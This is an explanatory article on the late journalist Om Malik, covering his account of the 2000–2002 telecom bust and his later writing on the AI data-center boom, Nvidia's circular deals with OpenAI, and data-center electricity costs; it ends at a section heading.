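# Om Malik on the AI data-center boom, its electricity demand and Nvidia

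## Om Malik and the telecom bust of 2000 to 2002

Om Malik (1966–2026) was a technology journalist who covered the telecom industry through its boom and collapse around 2000. He founded the news site Gigaom in 2001 and later became an investor at the venture capital firm True Ventures. In his last years he wrote essays on his own site, om.co, and on Crazy Stupid Tech, a publication he ran with the journalist Fred Vogelstein. Much of this writing was about the physical side of the AI boom: the data centers, the electricity they use, and the chip maker Nvidia. His family announced in Om.co's *Om Malik, 1966-2026* (2026) that he died on 24 June 2026 at Stanford Hospital after a long heart illness. He was 59, though Keys (2026) gives his age as 60 in *Om Malik, technology analyst and journalist, dies at 60*.

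Much of the AI boom consists of building data centers. The main builders are the hyperscalers, companies that run computing at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. They fill the data centers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI models train and run. Owners of the largest sites measure their power needs in gigawatts, or billions of watts. The spending is capital expenditure (capex), money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz put American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure at $300 billion to $400 billion for 2025. Malik had watched an earlier boom in network building from close up, and he drew on it for much of what he later said about the AI boom.

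### From chips to networks

Malik grew up in Delhi, where his family had no telephone at home for years. When his parents finally got one, the family held a religious ceremony and the neighborhood celebrated, he recalled in 2024 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Om Malik About Tech’s History and Future*. He earned a degree in chemistry, moved to New York in the early 1990s, and got a job at Quick Nikkei News, a Japanese-owned news service, covering microcontrollers, the small chips inside appliances and machines. He went on to cover memory chips, processors, computer systems, and finally network equipment makers such as Cisco and 3Com.

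At Forbes, his next employer, Malik learned to look three or four layers below the obvious. He told Stratechery that if the price of oil rises, the obvious story is that car sales will fall, while the Forbes story is that McDonald's will sell less because fewer people are on the freeway. Katie Fehrenbacher, one of the first Gigaom reporters, described the habit that came from this training in a tribute reprinted in *Remembering the graciousness of Om Malik* (Roush, 2026). She wrote that he used his knowledge of the underlying infrastructure to predict how people would use a technology.

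Malik joined Red Herring, a magazine about technology and its investors, in July 2000, according to the publisher's biography on the bookseller Powell's site. He moved to Business 2.0 a few years later. He started Gigaom in 2001 as a one-person blog. It grew into a media and research company with seed money from True Ventures, and closed in March 2015.

### *Broadbandits*

John Wiley & Sons published Malik's book, *Broadbandits: Inside the $750 Billion Telecom Heist*, in 2003. Two decades later, he described it to Stratechery as "a little handbook of all the scandals". In the book, Malik argued that the telecom bubble was bigger than the dot-com bubble of the same period, and that a fairly small group of people inflated it and came away rich while their companies failed.

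According to the publisher's synopsis, Malik chiefly blamed the "fiber barons" Bernie Ebbers of WorldCom, Gary Winnick of Global Crossing and Joe Nacchio of Qwest. He also blamed Jack Grubman, Wall Street's leading telecom stock analyst, who in his account had played both sides of the fence, and the pundit George Gilder, who had supplied the prophecies. To support the charge of greed, Malik went beyond anecdote and added up the insiders' stock sales to show how much each had taken out, as getAbstract's *Broadbandits* notes.

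The $750 billion in the subtitle is Malik's estimate of the capital that investors lost when the bubble burst, and only a small part of it can have ended up with the people in the book. An essay copied on askhoma's *Dark fiber* (2017) calls the estimate reasonable but adds that nobody can calculate the loss with certainty. Malik (2003) also wrote in Red Herring that February that more than a trillion dollars of market capitalization had vanished. That figure measures something different, because market capitalization is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares, and it can disappear without anyone having invested that amount.

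Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who had measured internet traffic during the boom, wrote in a comment for the book that many of its characters were fools and many others rogues. The distinction matters for drawing lessons from the bust, because prosecutors can deal with rogues, but honest people can also wreck a boom, and that is a harder problem to solve.

### How the boom failed

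The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local phone markets to competition. WorldCom then paid $14 billion for MFS, which had built a modest business taking the best customers from the local phone monopolies. The price prompted scores of similar carriers to start up within a few years. According to Malik, the expansion of 1996 and 1997 seemed justified because the new dot-coms needed bandwidth.

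Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* that more than a dozen companies built expensive networks because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three months. The US Commerce Department repeated the idea in 1998, stating that traffic "doubles every 100 days", a line the technology site Neowin reprinted from Dreazen's article. Fortune (2025) traces the claim to WorldCom and puts the true rate at about one doubling a year.

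A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 25,000-fold in four years, while one that doubles every year grows 16-fold in four years. Growth at the slower rate is still fast, but it would not come close to filling a network planned for the faster one.

Scott Cleland, a telecom analyst, thought the companies knew the growth figure was inflated. He called the bubble "the trillion dollar fib" in an interview for PBS Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix*, and argued that the carriers, their bankers and their investors had no incentive to burst it. But a carrier could forecast demand correctly and still go under because of its rivals' forecasts. Global Crossing's business plan for undersea cable assumed that demand would double each year, which was correct, according to a consultant on the later litigation who posted to the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network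 engineers. The company's mistake was to assume that rivals would struggle to get the special fiber, ships and permits. Rivals got them without much trouble, and many had entered the market because they believed the inflated figure.

IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) estimates that telecom companies spent over $100 billion laying fiber across the United States. Most of the money was borrowed. By mid-2001, siliconindia reported, about a dozen carriers had built 41 cross-country networks and had raised much of the capital by selling junk bonds, the high-interest debt of companies with weak credit. The carriers owed interest on these bonds whether or not their cables carried any traffic.

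#### Lucent lends to its customers

Equipment makers also lent to their customers. In vendor financing, a supplier lends to or invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. Lucent Technologies, the former equipment arm of AT&T, was the largest maker of telecom gear in North America. The accounting made vendor financing attractive because Lucent could generally book revenue when it delivered the equipment, as long as it judged that the customer would pay. Lucent was then still owed the loan by a company that might have no profits and heavy junk-bond debt.

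Lucent disclosed the sums in its annual filings, which Redfield (2001), in *Lucent Technologies Research Report*, quoted at length:

| Lucent's customer financing | 30 September 1999 | 30 September 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit promised to customers | $7.1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Portion advanced and outstanding | $1.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Guarantees promised for customers' debts | $420 million | $1.4 billion |
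| Portion outstanding | $310 million | $770 million |

The two promises for 2000 add up to $8.1 billion, the figure usually cited to show Lucent's folly. Internet News' *Lucent Still Sees Light At End Of Tunnel* describes this as credit that Lucent had "extended", which is an overstatement because customers had drawn, or borrowed under guarantee, only about $2.1 billion. Tunguz calculates that the full $8.1 billion was 24 percent of Lucent's annual revenue of $33.6 billion; the amount actually outstanding was about 6 percent. Anyone who compares a later boom to Lucent, as Malik did with Nvidia, should specify which amount they mean.

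Redfield, an accountant, read these figures in January 2001, wrote that at first glance "things look okay here", and rated the stock a strong buy for investors who could bear the risk. By September 2001 customers had drawn $3.0 billion, and Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion of that as probably lost. Lucent Technologies (2002) reported total provisions for bad debts and customer loans of $2.2 billion in fiscal 2001 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2002. The damage to sales was worse. Revenue fell 26 percent in fiscal 2001 and 42 percent in fiscal 2002, to less than half its level two years earlier. In fiscal 2001 Lucent also took charges for the departure of about 39,000 employees.

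Winstar, a carrier that sold wireless broadband to businesses, went through the whole cycle. eWeek reported that Lucent extended it $2 billion in financing and Cisco $500 million to buy equipment from them. In April 2001 Winstar missed about $75 million in interest payments, filed for bankruptcy, and sued Lucent for $10 billion over a broken supply agreement, according to *Winstar bankruptcy, lawsuit detail ugly side of vendor financing* (Gregson, 2001).

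The fraud case against Lucent also involved Winstar. In May 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission charged that Lucent had improperly booked about $1.148 billion of revenue in fiscal 2000, including a $125 million software sale to Winstar with a hidden side agreement. Lucent settled without admitting or denying the charges and paid a $25 million penalty, which the SEC (2004) attributed to Lucent's lack of cooperation. The charges concerned concealed promises to customers. Lucent's lending to customers, which cost it billions, was legal and disclosed.

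Malik had watched smaller versions of the same thing happen. Red Herring's *Sigma Networks goes dark* (2002), a short item he kept on his own site, describes a San Jose carrier that launched in February 2001 and stopped operating in January 2002. The company had raised $155 million in equity and $290 million in debt, and most of the debt was vendor financing from Cisco, Comdisco and EMC. It owned no cable and leased other companies' idle fiber, which any competitor could also do.

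#### Swaps, dark fiber and bankruptcy

Carriers could also increase their reported revenue without gaining customers by trading rights to use each other's lines. Each company immediately booked the capacity it gave up as income. It recorded the capacity it received as an asset and spread the cost over the asset's expected useful life through depreciation. Both companies appeared to have grown, but neither had any more cash to pay its bondholders. WorldCom, Qwest and 360 Communications overstated their revenue with these capacity swaps, according to the blog telefrieden.

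Most of the cable was dark fiber, which carries no traffic because nobody has attached lasers and receivers to its ends. Fortune reports that companies laid more than 80 million miles of fiber across the United States, and that 85 to 95 percent of the fiber laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the bust. Laser Focus World reported Odlyzko's estimate that US backbone traffic averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002, less than half of what one fully equipped fiber could carry.

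The industry disputed the glut. *Is Fiber Glut Real?* (2001) reports that the consultancy TeleChoice found more than 63 percent of routes between major US cities at or near capacity, and that its allies complained that the pessimists were counting dark fiber. Both sides could be right, because the working equipment on many routes was busy while the strands next to it were dark. Bandwidth prices kept falling because a carrier could light those strands for far less than the price of a new trench. After Global Crossing's bankruptcy, other analysts interviewed in *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) blamed carriers that had pursued growth at all costs.

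Malik's account in Red Herring combines the two explanations. Excessive funding created overcapacity, which led to price wars, and the industry crashed under its debts when its dot-com customers failed. Tunguz counts 47 bankruptcies among the new local carriers between 2000 and 2003. WorldCom also went bankrupt. The established phone companies cut back too, and Lucent reported that capital spending by US wireline carriers fell about 40 percent.

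### What the cable was good for

The article in which Malik laid out that sequence was mainly about the entrepreneurs who were buying failed carriers' assets. He compared them to the rag pickers on the edges of cities in poor countries. Some of the prices he reported were very low, including $250 million for Global Crossing and about $120 million plus debt for its Asian affiliate. One of the buyers, Singapore Technologies Telemedia, had also just merged its hosting business with two data-center operators under the name Equinix. Malik hoped these purchases would become the base of a saner industry.

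In 2024 Malik told Stratechery that Google bought dark fiber, cheap routers and cheap switches after the crash, and could not have built its network or reached its scale without them. He concluded from his own home connections, which had started at 256 kilobits per second, that each jump in bandwidth made room for a new class of applications. He said Google took off when households had 5 to 15 megabits per second, and Facebook when they had 10 to 50.

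The glut, however, was in long-haul cable between cities, and the lines into people's homes were a separate and continuing expense. According to Fortune (2011), high-speed home connections in the United States rose from 2 million to 74 million between 2000 and 2010, while the nation's total telecom bill shrank. Over the same decade, American network companies of every type, including cable and cellular, destroyed nearly $200 billion of their investors' wealth. The public did get cheap broadband, but investors' losses in the 2001 bust did not pay for all of it. Investors went on subsidizing the network for years afterwards, and much of the profit from the services that ran over it went to companies that had not laid the cable.

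### Where Malik stood

Malik reported on the bust firsthand, and he also made his living from technology investment. He worked briefly for the investment firm Hambrecht & Quist Asia Pacific in 2000. True Ventures, which had funded Gigaom, made him a venture partner in 2008, about nine months after a major heart attack, and a full partner in 2014. In a 2021 biography, Malik wrote that he had invested in networking and infrastructure there and became partner emeritus in 2020. He had stepped back before the AI boom began, though he still described his role as guiding the firm toward bigger and bolder risks. His site listed his board seats and investments, which were mostly in small private companies, such as the infrastructure startup Ditto and the industrial-sensor company Petasense.

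Malik was optimistic about bubbles before he became a startup investor at True, a job that gave him a financial interest in people believing in new technology. He explained his optimism differently. During the dot-com years, the venture capitalist John Doerr called the internet the greatest opportunity to create wealth in human history, and Malik mocked the remark in a piece for Forbes.com. He told Stratechery that the piece was the worst thing he had ever written and that he still apologized to Doerr whenever they met.

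## Malik on Nvidia, from ChatGPT to the deals with its own customers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Nvidia was already the main supplier of GPUs to AI labs. A year later, Malik (2023) opened *A letter from Om. Issue #15/2023* with a quotation from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who called generative AI bigger than the PC and mobile, and soon bigger than the internet. Malik agreed that it was a major shift and was most interested in the hardware. He wrote that AI could need as much new infrastructure as mobile phones and cloud computing had, and that he planned to write more about it.

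In January 2024 Malik told Stratechery that AI surprised people because they had stopped looking at hardware. "The chips always tell you," he said. Google had been spending heavily on its own AI chips three or four years earlier, and cryptocurrency miners had started using GPUs for heavy calculation. Malik thought this made it fairly obvious where technology would be 18 to 24 months later, though he said so in hindsight.

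He also said that Lucent had pioneered vendor financing, "the same thing what Nvidia is doing, same thing what Microsoft is ...". He said this about twenty months before Nvidia announced the OpenAI deal that made the comparison common. He did not name any transactions or predict a collapse, and he immediately went on to discuss the useful dark fiber that the telecom bust had left behind.

### Why customers buy from Nvidia

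Lucent had strong competitors and lent partly to win orders, whereas Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives. Willison's *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (2025) summarizes four reasons for this from a January 2025 essay by Jeffrey Emanuel, who has worked in computer science and investment analysis. Nvidia has good drivers for Linux, the operating system that most data centers run; CUDA, its software platform for programming GPUs; fast connections between chips; and profits that pay for research into the next generation of all three.

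A GPU is fast because it does thousands of small calculations at once, but someone has to divide up the work. CUDA does much of this for the programmer and includes ready-made routines for common AI operations, which Nvidia tunes for each new chip. A company that moves to another supplier has to rewrite and retest whatever it built on CUDA. Google designs its own AI chips but still buys Nvidia's to rent to its cloud customers, and the forum summary *Long form Interview with Dylan Patel* suggests that CUDA is probably the reason.

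Nvidia got the connections between chips from Mellanox, a networking company it agreed to buy in 2019. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so a lab splits the work across thousands of them, and the GPUs have to exchange results at every step. If a step takes 80 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of waiting for data, expensive hardware sits idle a fifth of the time. A rival with an equally fast chip but a slower network would therefore have a worse product.

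Nvidia now sells complete systems of connected chips. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said a rack of its Blackwell systems weighs three tons and that other chip companies lack the engineers to connect and cool so many chips together. At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Huang also presented Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, as a system platform, according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026).

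Nvidia also reserves scarce supplies early. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes its chips, and TSMC's most advanced production lines have limited capacity. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) put Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers at nearly $100 billion, and reported a SemiAnalysis estimate closer to $250 billion that counts broader obligations. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jensen Huang* that if the next several years were "a trillion dollars in scale, we have the supply chain to do it". A competitor that wants the same production lines has to wait or find others. But if orders fell, Nvidia would owe its suppliers a great deal of money.

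The most serious competition comes from Nvidia's largest customers. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin, and it depends less on CUDA because it writes much of its own software. Google has used its own tensor processing units (TPUs) for years. Dylan Patel put Nvidia's share of purchased AI workloads at 98 percent, but that figure excludes the work Google runs on its own chips. OpenAI has also announced its own chip, Jalapeño, which Stratechery's *Chips* counts as pressure on Nvidia.

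### DeepSeek

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 percent, cutting almost $600 billion from its market value. Many commentators blamed DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released R1, a freely downloadable model that competed with OpenAI's o1. Investors feared that if a lab could build such a model with much less computing power, the world would need fewer GPUs.

Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* disputed this. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and R1 had come out on 20 January, a week before the market reacted. Nvidia made a similar case in a statement that Slashdot's *Nvidia Dismisses China AI Threat, Says DeepSeek Still Needs Its Chips* (2025) reported. The company called R1 a perfect example of "Test Time Scaling", which improves a model's answers by having it do more computation for each one. Such a model may be cheap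 to train but still need many GPUs to run.

In *AI, China & Copium*, Malik (2025) took DeepSeek more seriously as a competitor. He wrote that it reflected a different way of thinking about AI and showed that others could leapfrog the big companies by being clever. He was not surprised that the gap between China and the United States was narrowing, because China had spent ten years on its "Made in China 2025" program.

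Both readings held up reasonably well. A 17 percent drop that erased $600 billion implies that Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion that evening, and by Malik's account its value was approaching $4.5 trillion eight months later. Buyers ordered more chips even though DeepSeek had shown that labs could economize on them.

### The $100 billion letter of intent

An announcement with OpenAI pushed Nvidia toward $4.5 trillion that September. The two companies had signed a letter of intent to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Fierce Network's *What Nvidia and OpenAI's $100B agreement means for telcos* correctly described the letter as non-binding. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into service. In *28 September 2025*, an issue of his technology newsletter, Evans (2025) estimated that the data centers could cost $500 billion to $600 billion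 in total and wrote that for Nvidia the plan looked "a lot like vendor financing".

Dividing by ten gives the amounts for one gigawatt. The table uses the lower cost estimate, $50 billion, and an illustrative figure of $35 billion for the part spent on Nvidia's equipment.

| Payment for one gigawatt | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of OpenAI shares | Nvidia | OpenAI | $10 billion |
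| All other funding | Investors, lenders and OpenAI's customers | OpenAI or its cloud provider | $40 billion |
| Chips and systems | OpenAI or its cloud provider | Nvidia | $35 billion |
| Land, buildings, power and the rest | OpenAI or its cloud provider | Other suppliers | $15 billion |

On these numbers, Nvidia reports $35 billion in sales, including $10 billion that was originally its own money. It receives a net $25 billion in cash, before the cost of making the equipment, and owns $10 billion of OpenAI shares. For a total of ten gigawatts, outsiders would have to provide $400 billion.

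The arrangement also involves a cloud provider, Oracle, with which OpenAI had just signed a five-year, $300 billion contract. The Singju Post (2025) headed its transcript of Dylan Patel's explanation "The OpenAI-Nvidia-Oracle Triangle". In such a triangle, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle buys chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia invests in OpenAI. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year. Malik later noted that OpenAI's announced commitments of $1.4 trillion were more than a hundred times its revenue. That puts its revenue below $14 billion, so most of the money would have to come from investors and lenders for years.

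### "The deal was never real"

On 2 February 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was having second thoughts, Malik (2026) wrote his fullest account of the plan. He concluded that "the deal was never real" and called it "a press release dressed up as a partnership". He cited the original press release, in which Nvidia called the deal a letter of intent and said it might invest up to $100 billion over time, with the first systems arriving only in the second half of 2026. He thought anyone who had read it should have expected what followed, and that the alarm at Nvidia's apparent retreat was as overdone as the initial excitement.

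Malik called this the announcement economy, in which a company announces an enormous figure, the headlines follow, the stock moves, and it hardly matters whether the deal closes. Nvidia was worth about $4.5 trillion, and its shares had risen 4 percent on the news. That added some $170 billion to its value, more than the maximum it had offered to invest.

Malik had more respect for Huang's judgment than for the announcement. According to the Journal, Huang had privately criticized a lack of discipline in OpenAI's approach to business. Malik took this as "a pretty strong condemnation", since Nvidia could also see how other labs were doing, including Anthropic, to which it had committed up to $10 billion in November 2025. But he saw that Huang was in a difficult position, because OpenAI was reportedly among Nvidia's largest customers and Nvidia's sales would suffer if it fell behind. In a later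 post, *More Magic Math from OpenAI?*, Malik recalled Huang saying that OpenAI was not a well-run business, which is blunter than what the Journal had reported.

At the end of February OpenAI announced $110 billion in new funding. Nvidia's part was $30 billion, which Malik (2026), in *Amazon & The Cost of (AI) Lateness*, noted was "not the headliner $100 billion announced last September". He had used the $110 billion figure himself, and a reader on social media objected that it isn't money until it's money, so he checked the companies' securities filings. On 2 March Malik (2026), in *$110 Billion in Name Only*, reported that no cash was committed on day one. The round later closed at $122 billion, and The Information stressed that these were commitments and that much of the money was due later. Amazon, for example, had promised $50 billion and was putting up $15 billion at first.

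### Inference and memory

Two weeks after he wrote about the missing cash, Malik defended an even larger number. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang told the March conference, "I see through 2027 at least $1 trillion," and predicted that Nvidia would still be short of supply. In *What To Read This Weekend*, Malik (2026) summarized his essay on the speech, *Jensen's Trillion Dollar Token Factory*, and wrote that the boast made sense. He described it as a claim that Nvidia would quadruple its revenue to above a trillion dollars. That overstates Huang's claim, which was about total demand over several years.

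Malik's argument was about inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests rather than training a new one. He thought AI was moving from a "capex" (capital expenditure) phase, in which companies buy chips in the hope that demand will come, to an "opex" (operating expenditure) phase, in which customers pay for AI every month because they use it. His evidence was that Anthropic was adding about a billion dollars in revenue every week or so, by which he presumably meant annualized revenue.

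Nvidia's chips are still a capital expense for whoever buys them, so the change Malik described is in who ultimately pays. If users cover the cost of the data centers, the industry depends less on investors passing money around. Some people worried that AI was becoming too cheap for users' spending to cover that cost, but Huang argued that the number of AI agents would grow so fast that total use would outpace the fall in price. If the price of a token, the small unit of text in which AI companies measure and sell their output, falls to a tenth, spending doubles if use rises twentyfold but halves if use rises only fivefold. Anthropic's growth in early 2026 was good evidence that use could rise fast enough to increase spending, though it came from only one company.

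In *Memory Is the Machine*, Malik (2026) found that by late April a Mac mini with 64 gigabytes of memory would take sixteen to eighteen weeks to ship from Apple's online store, and that Apple had dropped the Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes. The AI boom had caused a worldwide memory shortage, though he thought this explained only part of the delay. Hyperscalers were paying more too, and Malik noted that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned capex for 2026 to higher component prices.

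That spring he also argued that a widely shared quotation from an Nvidia vice president, Bryan Catanzaro, was misleading. Catanzaro had told Axios that computing cost his team far more than its employees did, and the remark spread as proof that AI was more expensive than people. Malik replied that Catanzaro's team does advanced AI research, so its computing bill naturally exceeds its payroll, but most companies are not building frontier models.

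### The dispute over circular deals

Critics had called the OpenAI plan circular almost as soon as Nvidia announced it. In circular deals, chip makers, cloud companies and AI labs fund one another's purchases. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia’s $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question*, asked how much of the AI boom was Nvidia's own cash coming back to it. He listed Nvidia's other stakes, including those in Nebius and Nscale, two neoclouds, or newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Two weeks after the Nvidia announcement, OpenAI struck a similar deal with Nvidia's rival AMD, but in this one OpenAI stood to receive stock in its supplier, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025). One commentator told Fast Company Middle East that such deals were "not a validation of organic demand for AI" and blurred the line between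 customer revenue and partner investments.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, preferred to compare Nvidia with Cisco, as Rogelberg reported in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (2025). Cisco survived the telecom bust, but its shares lost most of their value. On this view, Nvidia could be an excellent company with sound accounts and still be in trouble because its customers had overbuilt.

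Other analysts were calmer. Tunguz found the similarities with Lucent striking but thought the differences mattered, and Morningstar's *What Are Circular AI Chip Deals, and Should Investors Be Worried?* concluded that the deals were worth watching but, for now, no cause for alarm. The best argument for their view is the relative size of the deals. Lucent's promises to its customers equaled 24 percent of a year's revenue, while Nvidia's $30 billion, even if OpenAI spent all of it on Nvidia's products, would be 3 percent of the $1 trillion in demand that Huang expected through 2027. Nvidia was also profitable enough to absorb the loss of the entire $30 billion.

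The argument from equity is weaker. A shareholder cannot push OpenAI into default as a lender could, and gains if the company succeeds. But the same problems that would make OpenAI stop ordering chips would also lower the value of its shares, so Nvidia would take both losses together. Rising valuations can also make the investors look more profitable than they are. In Microsoft's quarterly filing, Malik found $5.9 billion of net gains from OpenAI over nine months, mostly because OpenAI's valuation had risen faster than Microsoft's share of it had shrunk. "Money for nothing," he wrote, and in his newsletter that week he said the hyperscalers were benefiting from "the circular economy of AI".

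Malik accepted much of the criticism of how these companies financed and advertised their plans, but he did not think the demand for AI was fake. In the post that dismissed the $100 billion deal, he called himself "a hundred percent a believer in our transition to the new AI world". His reasons for believing Huang's forecast in March concerned paying users and would hold even if Nvidia had never invested in a customer.

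Two months after Malik's death, Nvidia moved closer to what Lucent had done. In August 2026 it agreed to support the financing of an Ohio data center that SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company, was developing for OpenAI, one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Fortune (2026) reported that if OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would support certain lease and power payments and guarantee the value of parts of the completed site. When reports in July suggested that the guarantee might reach $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day. The final deal was for $105 billion, a liability that the 3 percent calculation does not include.

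## Malik on data centers, electricity and the cost of the boom, 2025 to June 2026

Nvidia's chips need buildings, cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity, and the chips' owners have to pay for most of this before any user pays them. Malik had seen an earlier version of this problem in the telecom boom. He wrote about the AI version from January 2025 until his death, often to question a very large, newly announced number.

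### What Malik wrote

On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a venture in which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to spend $500 billion on AI data centers. At the end of that week, Malik (2025), in *The Weekend (Is Here) Reader*, complained that the noise was drowning out the signals. He also mocked the head of "a trillion-dollar software giant" for talking like a late-night host. He probably meant Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who had said on television, when asked about Stargate's funding, that he was good for his own $80 billion. Malik set himself a new rule to keep quiet until he knew what he wanted to say and why.

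By 6 February, Malik (2025) had argued in *The Real Upside of DeepSeek* that the Chinese company challenged the belief that AI needs enormous data centers and billions of dollars of chips. He compared it with Google and with Juniper Networks, a maker of internet routers, which had both changed the infrastructure business by finding ways to do more with less. His bet was that DeepSeek would do the same. He added that the cost of chips was falling by a factor of three every year, while improvements in algorithms had sped up from doubling to about quadrupling. Together, those rates would cut the cost of a given result to about a twelfth after a year.

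Malik did not conclude that the hyperscalers would spend less. He quoted Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, on the early days of cloud computing, when Amazon charged 10 cents for an hour of computing and people expected companies' technology budgets to shrink. Companies paid less per unit but found so many new uses for computing that they spent more in total. Jassy sells computing and had an interest in making this argument, but Malik wrote that his own longer article made the same points.

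His colleague Vogelstein discussed whether AI is a bubble in "Boom, bubble, bust, boom. Why should AI be different?", an essay published in Crazy Stupid Tech on 21 November 2025. Vogelstein is the sole author, though he wrote partly on Malik's behalf. In a passage quoted by ma.tt (2025), he recalled that they had both covered the internet bubble and said that conversations about AI now "feel exactly like" those of 1999. Pixel Envy's *A.I. Mania Looks and Feels Bigger Than the .Com Bubble* quotes him calling the boom "arguably the biggest technology mania any of us have ever witnessed". It found the essay sobering but criticized it for ignoring jobs.

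Vogelstein still expected AI to be one of the biggest technology shifts in history, but he thought people were wrong about how soon it would happen. In 1999 people said that one internet year was worth seven ordinary ones, and he joked that if AI moved five times faster than that, a year would now be worth 35. Misjudging the timing can ruin a company that has borrowed to build. The telecom carriers correctly expected the internet to become enormous, but many went bankrupt before that happened.

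Malik returned to Stargate on 2 February 2026, in his post about the "announcement economy". He called the launch "great theater" and the capital actually committed "far murkier". Having lived through several bubbles, he regarded such press releases as posturing, meant to signal "dominance in AI infrastructure" to investors. OpenAI hoped to go public by the end of the year, and Malik wrote that "the math does not need to work" and thought every trillion-dollar figure helped the company's story.

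The hyperscalers' budgets were more solid, because these companies were already collecting the revenue that would pay much of the bill. That same week, Amazon said it would spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, and Meta had just said it might spend as much as $135 billion. With Microsoft and Google, the total came to more than $630 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

In March Malik described SoftBank's founder as "playing with fire (aka OpenAI)". In early May he told his newsletter readers that he had tried to explain the "crazy spending by Hyperscalers".

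Later that spring, Malik himself used the word bubble, after someone asked whether he knew a buyer for $10 million of Anthropic stock at a price that valued the company at $1 trillion. He wrote that "we are so deep in a bubble" that when people looked up, all they could see was data centers in orbit. He thought that until Anthropic filed its accounts with regulators, anyone paying that price was "buying the press release, not the financials". Shortly before, he had read SpaceX's 300-page prospectus and written that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would together raise more money than was raised in the whole dot-com bubble between 1995 and 2000. In the same post, he cited a warning from the financial analyst Paul Kedrosky that most of this money would come out of investors' existing holdings, because index funds would have to buy the new shares.

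### The argument about who wins

Readers of these posts could easily conclude that infrastructure will decide which companies win in AI. Malik supplied several parts of that argument, but a complete version needs more than he wrote:

1. AI will become a normal way of working with information, and users will keep paying for it.
2. Serving those users takes a great deal of computing, and total spending on computing rises even as each unit gets cheaper.
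3. Chips, memory and electricity are scarce enough that a latecomer cannot quickly buy what it needs.
4. Companies that build early will make expensive mistakes, so they need enough money to write them off and build again.
5. A company that is short of computing cannot make up for it with better software.
6. Therefore the companies with the cheapest and most secure supply of computing will win.

Malik made the first point in March 2026, when he wrote that he believed AI would be the new way of interacting with information. He made the second in his DeepSeek article. His April 2026 essay on the memory shortage supports part of the third, but the argument about electricity comes from the companies and from people who study energy.

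The reader has to add the fourth point. In an older essay, the venture firm Sequoia Capital treats the dispute over capital spending as one about speed, since anyone who expects AI to improve quickly should also expect today's data centers to become outdated quickly. A company can survive that only if it can afford large write-offs.

The fifth is the weakest, and Malik's own writing counts against it. If DeepSeek could approach the best models with much less hardware, owning the most hardware does not guarantee having the best model. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, gave a more careful version in *DeepSeek has called into question Big AI’s trillion-dollar assumption* (2025). He said that "whoever controls the infrastructure will control a lot of the market", but made this depend on the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve steadily as labs train them with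 more computing power.

The argument is stronger if it is about serving users. A lab can train a good model cheaply and still lose customers because it has too few chips to serve them. But a company can control infrastructure without paying to build it. Google benefited from the telecom boom by buying from companies that had lost money in it, and an AI company that waits might do the same.

### What a gigawatt site contains

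Crusoe, which builds data centers around sources of energy, is developing Stargate's first large site in Abilene, West Texas. MCJ's *Chase Lochmiller, CEO and Co-founder of Crusoe* gives the project's size as 1.2 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, it will cost $32 billion and cover more land than 450 soccer fields. It will have over 250 times the computing power of the supercomputer that trained GPT-4 and need enough electricity to serve Seattle's population.

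Most of the money at a site like this goes to racks of GPUs and the network that connects them. The rest pays for the halls, cooling equipment, transformers that step down high-voltage power, and backup power.

At $32 billion for 1.2 gigawatts, Abilene costs about $27 billion per gigawatt, roughly half the figure implied by Evans's estimate for the OpenAI and Nvidia plan. The chips differ, and the two estimates may not include the same things, so a cost per gigawatt is of little use without an explanation of what it covers.

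Abilene would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours) if it constantly drew its full 1.2 gigawatts. Data centers in the United States used 183 terawatt-hours in 2024, according to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, so Abilene would use nearly 6 percent as much.

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. If, for illustration, $19 billion of Abilene's $32 billion pays for chips that last five years, those chips would lose about $317 million in value every month, even when switched off. At an assumed price of $50 per megawatt-hour, power for the whole site would cost about $44 million a month. An owner whose chips were idle for lack of power would therefore pay double for electricity to start a month sooner.

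### Why the grid takes longer than the building

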